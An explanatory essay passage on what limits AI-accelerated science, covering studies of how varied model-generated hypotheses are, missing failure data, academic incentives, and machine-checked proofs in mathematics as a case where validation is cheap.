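Some researchers think the main limit is the supply of good ideas. If AI systems keep proposing the same few hypotheses, or ones that would teach scientists little, extra laboratories to test them will lead to few extra discoveries.

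Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four developers to propose new hypotheses extending 102 papers in materials science and biology. Each model gave ten answers per paper. The team estimated how many distinct hypotheses each set of ten contained, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 10 (all completely different). Ten answers from a single model contained 2.9 distinct hypotheses for the materials papers and 2.6 for the biology papers. Taking one answer from each of ten models raised these figures only to 3.6 and 3.1.

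A laboratory that asked ten models for advice would therefore get only slightly more variety than if it asked one model ten times. Bisht and colleagues think this is partly because developers train models to give answers people prefer, which favours the consensus. But the researchers did not give ten scientists the same task, and scientists' suggestions might also have overlapped a good deal, because every hypothesis had to extend the same paper.

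Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, and got a different result. They gave 26 models the background and central puzzle from recent papers, without the scientists' hypotheses. Older kinds of model tended to converge on similar ideas, but models trained to reason before answering produced hypotheses about as varied as the scientists'. Convergence may therefore be a weakness of some models more than of AI in general.

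Bao and colleagues found a clearer gap between scientists and models in hypotheses predicting that an expected effect is absent. Scientists proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists proposed one, no model did. Such hypotheses can be valuable because showing that an effect does not exist may save other laboratories years of work.

The researchers also asked the scientists to rate AI hypotheses drawn from their own papers, and 5,259 people provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought likely to be true, while novelty and ease of testing mattered less. This caution makes sense when experiments are expensive, but it could lead laboratories to use AI mainly for safe projects. In the survey that Codreanu co-led, nearly half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer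 work.

AI was not much help in choosing between hypotheses. When Bao and colleagues had language models rate the same hypotheses, the models' scores correlated only weakly with the scientists' scores, at 0.35 or less. The models rated almost everything as fairly good, and they rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. A model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better, picking the hypothesis that a scientist considered more novel in 69% of biology pairs. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time.

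That trained model could help a laboratory sort a long list of hypotheses. But it predicts scientists' opinions, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses they rated highly were true. The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses. The study therefore shows how far current models are from matching experts' judgement, but it doesn't show how well they would choose experiments.

### Missing failures and bad incentives

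Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, attributes much of the limit on AI-assisted discovery to data. Researchers often leave failed experiments out of their papers and may take a long time to publish the successful ones. AI systems therefore learn from a record that is late and skewed towards success. Ding cites a project in which chemists trained a model on old laboratory records that included the failures. The conditions it recommended for making new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by people. This halved the failure rate but saved only about one test in eight, because most of the chemists' choices already worked. The saving could be much larger in fields where most tests fail.

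Bisht and colleagues add that papers leave out much of what experienced scientists know, such as which recipes work only with an undocumented adjustment. A larger model trained on the same papers would not learn this.

A shortage of data is partly the same bottleneck as validation, because new data mostly come from experiments. But recording failures takes little effort compared with repeating them. Some new methods also produce data in bulk. Ding describes a project that made about 776,000 measurements of protein stability. Data like these could help AI choose better candidates, and the example of the two-year project suggests that better choices would bring the largest gains.

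Other researchers blame institutions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* argues that science rewards speed and volume, which makes AI tools attractive whether or not they improve rigour. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the tools did not necessarily cause the difference. But if careers depend on publishing new findings, laboratories will probably use any extra capacity to produce more of them rather than check old ones.

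Institutions also slow validation directly. More than half the time spent on the cancer replications went to work outside the laboratory, such as planning, getting materials and review. AI could do some of this work, but it cannot make a university sign an agreement to share materials.

Poor hypotheses and missing data both lower the share of tests that succeed, which makes scarce laboratory time more valuable. Both problems are therefore worth fixing, but they are only weak evidence that testing isn't a limit.

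### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Validation can be much faster in mathematics than in materials science. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. Bisht and colleagues note that the program accepts the proof or reports any errors within seconds. By contrast, calculating whether a new material is stable can take hours and gives only an approximate answer. Trying to make the material can take months, and the scientists must then work out what they have made.

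Famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science have been solved in quick succession in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof came with a version for Lean. Later that month, the company's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. That result also came with a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

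Checking a proof by machine nearly completes its validation, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Mathematicians also have to understand the proof if they want to use its ideas elsewhere. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI proofs at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries, leaving mathematicians to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

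In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Famous problems are often valuable because of the ideas people develop while working on them, and a proof that nobody can follow may provide few such ideas.

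It is still unclear how scarce understanding will be. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so people came to understand that result quickly. Other proofs may be much harder to simplify, and if many kept arriving, researchers would have less time for each. This matters less in medicine, where patients can benefit from a drug that nobody can explain, such as lithium.

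The contrast between mathematics and biology supports the argument that validation is the bottleneck. Much the same AI models have transformed mathematics, where checking is quick, while Hall reports nothing like the same acceleration in drug discovery. But mathematical proofs also require no new measurements, and developers can use proof checkers to train their models by rewarding each correct proof. So faster experiments alone would probably not make biology advance as quickly as mathematics has.

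A proof checker is also a far better test than any laboratory test. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, its predictive validity is almost exactly 1, because a proof that passes the check establishes the theorem. By contrast, if robots made binding assays a thousand times cheaper, researchers would find many more molecules that bind to a target, but still would not know which were medicines.

The progress in mathematics therefore suggests that AI will speed up laboratory science most where researchers can quickly measure something close to what they want to know. For example, a chemist looking for a cheaper way to make a protein can measure the yield and cost directly, while a doctor trying to slow Alzheimer's disease has to follow patients over time.
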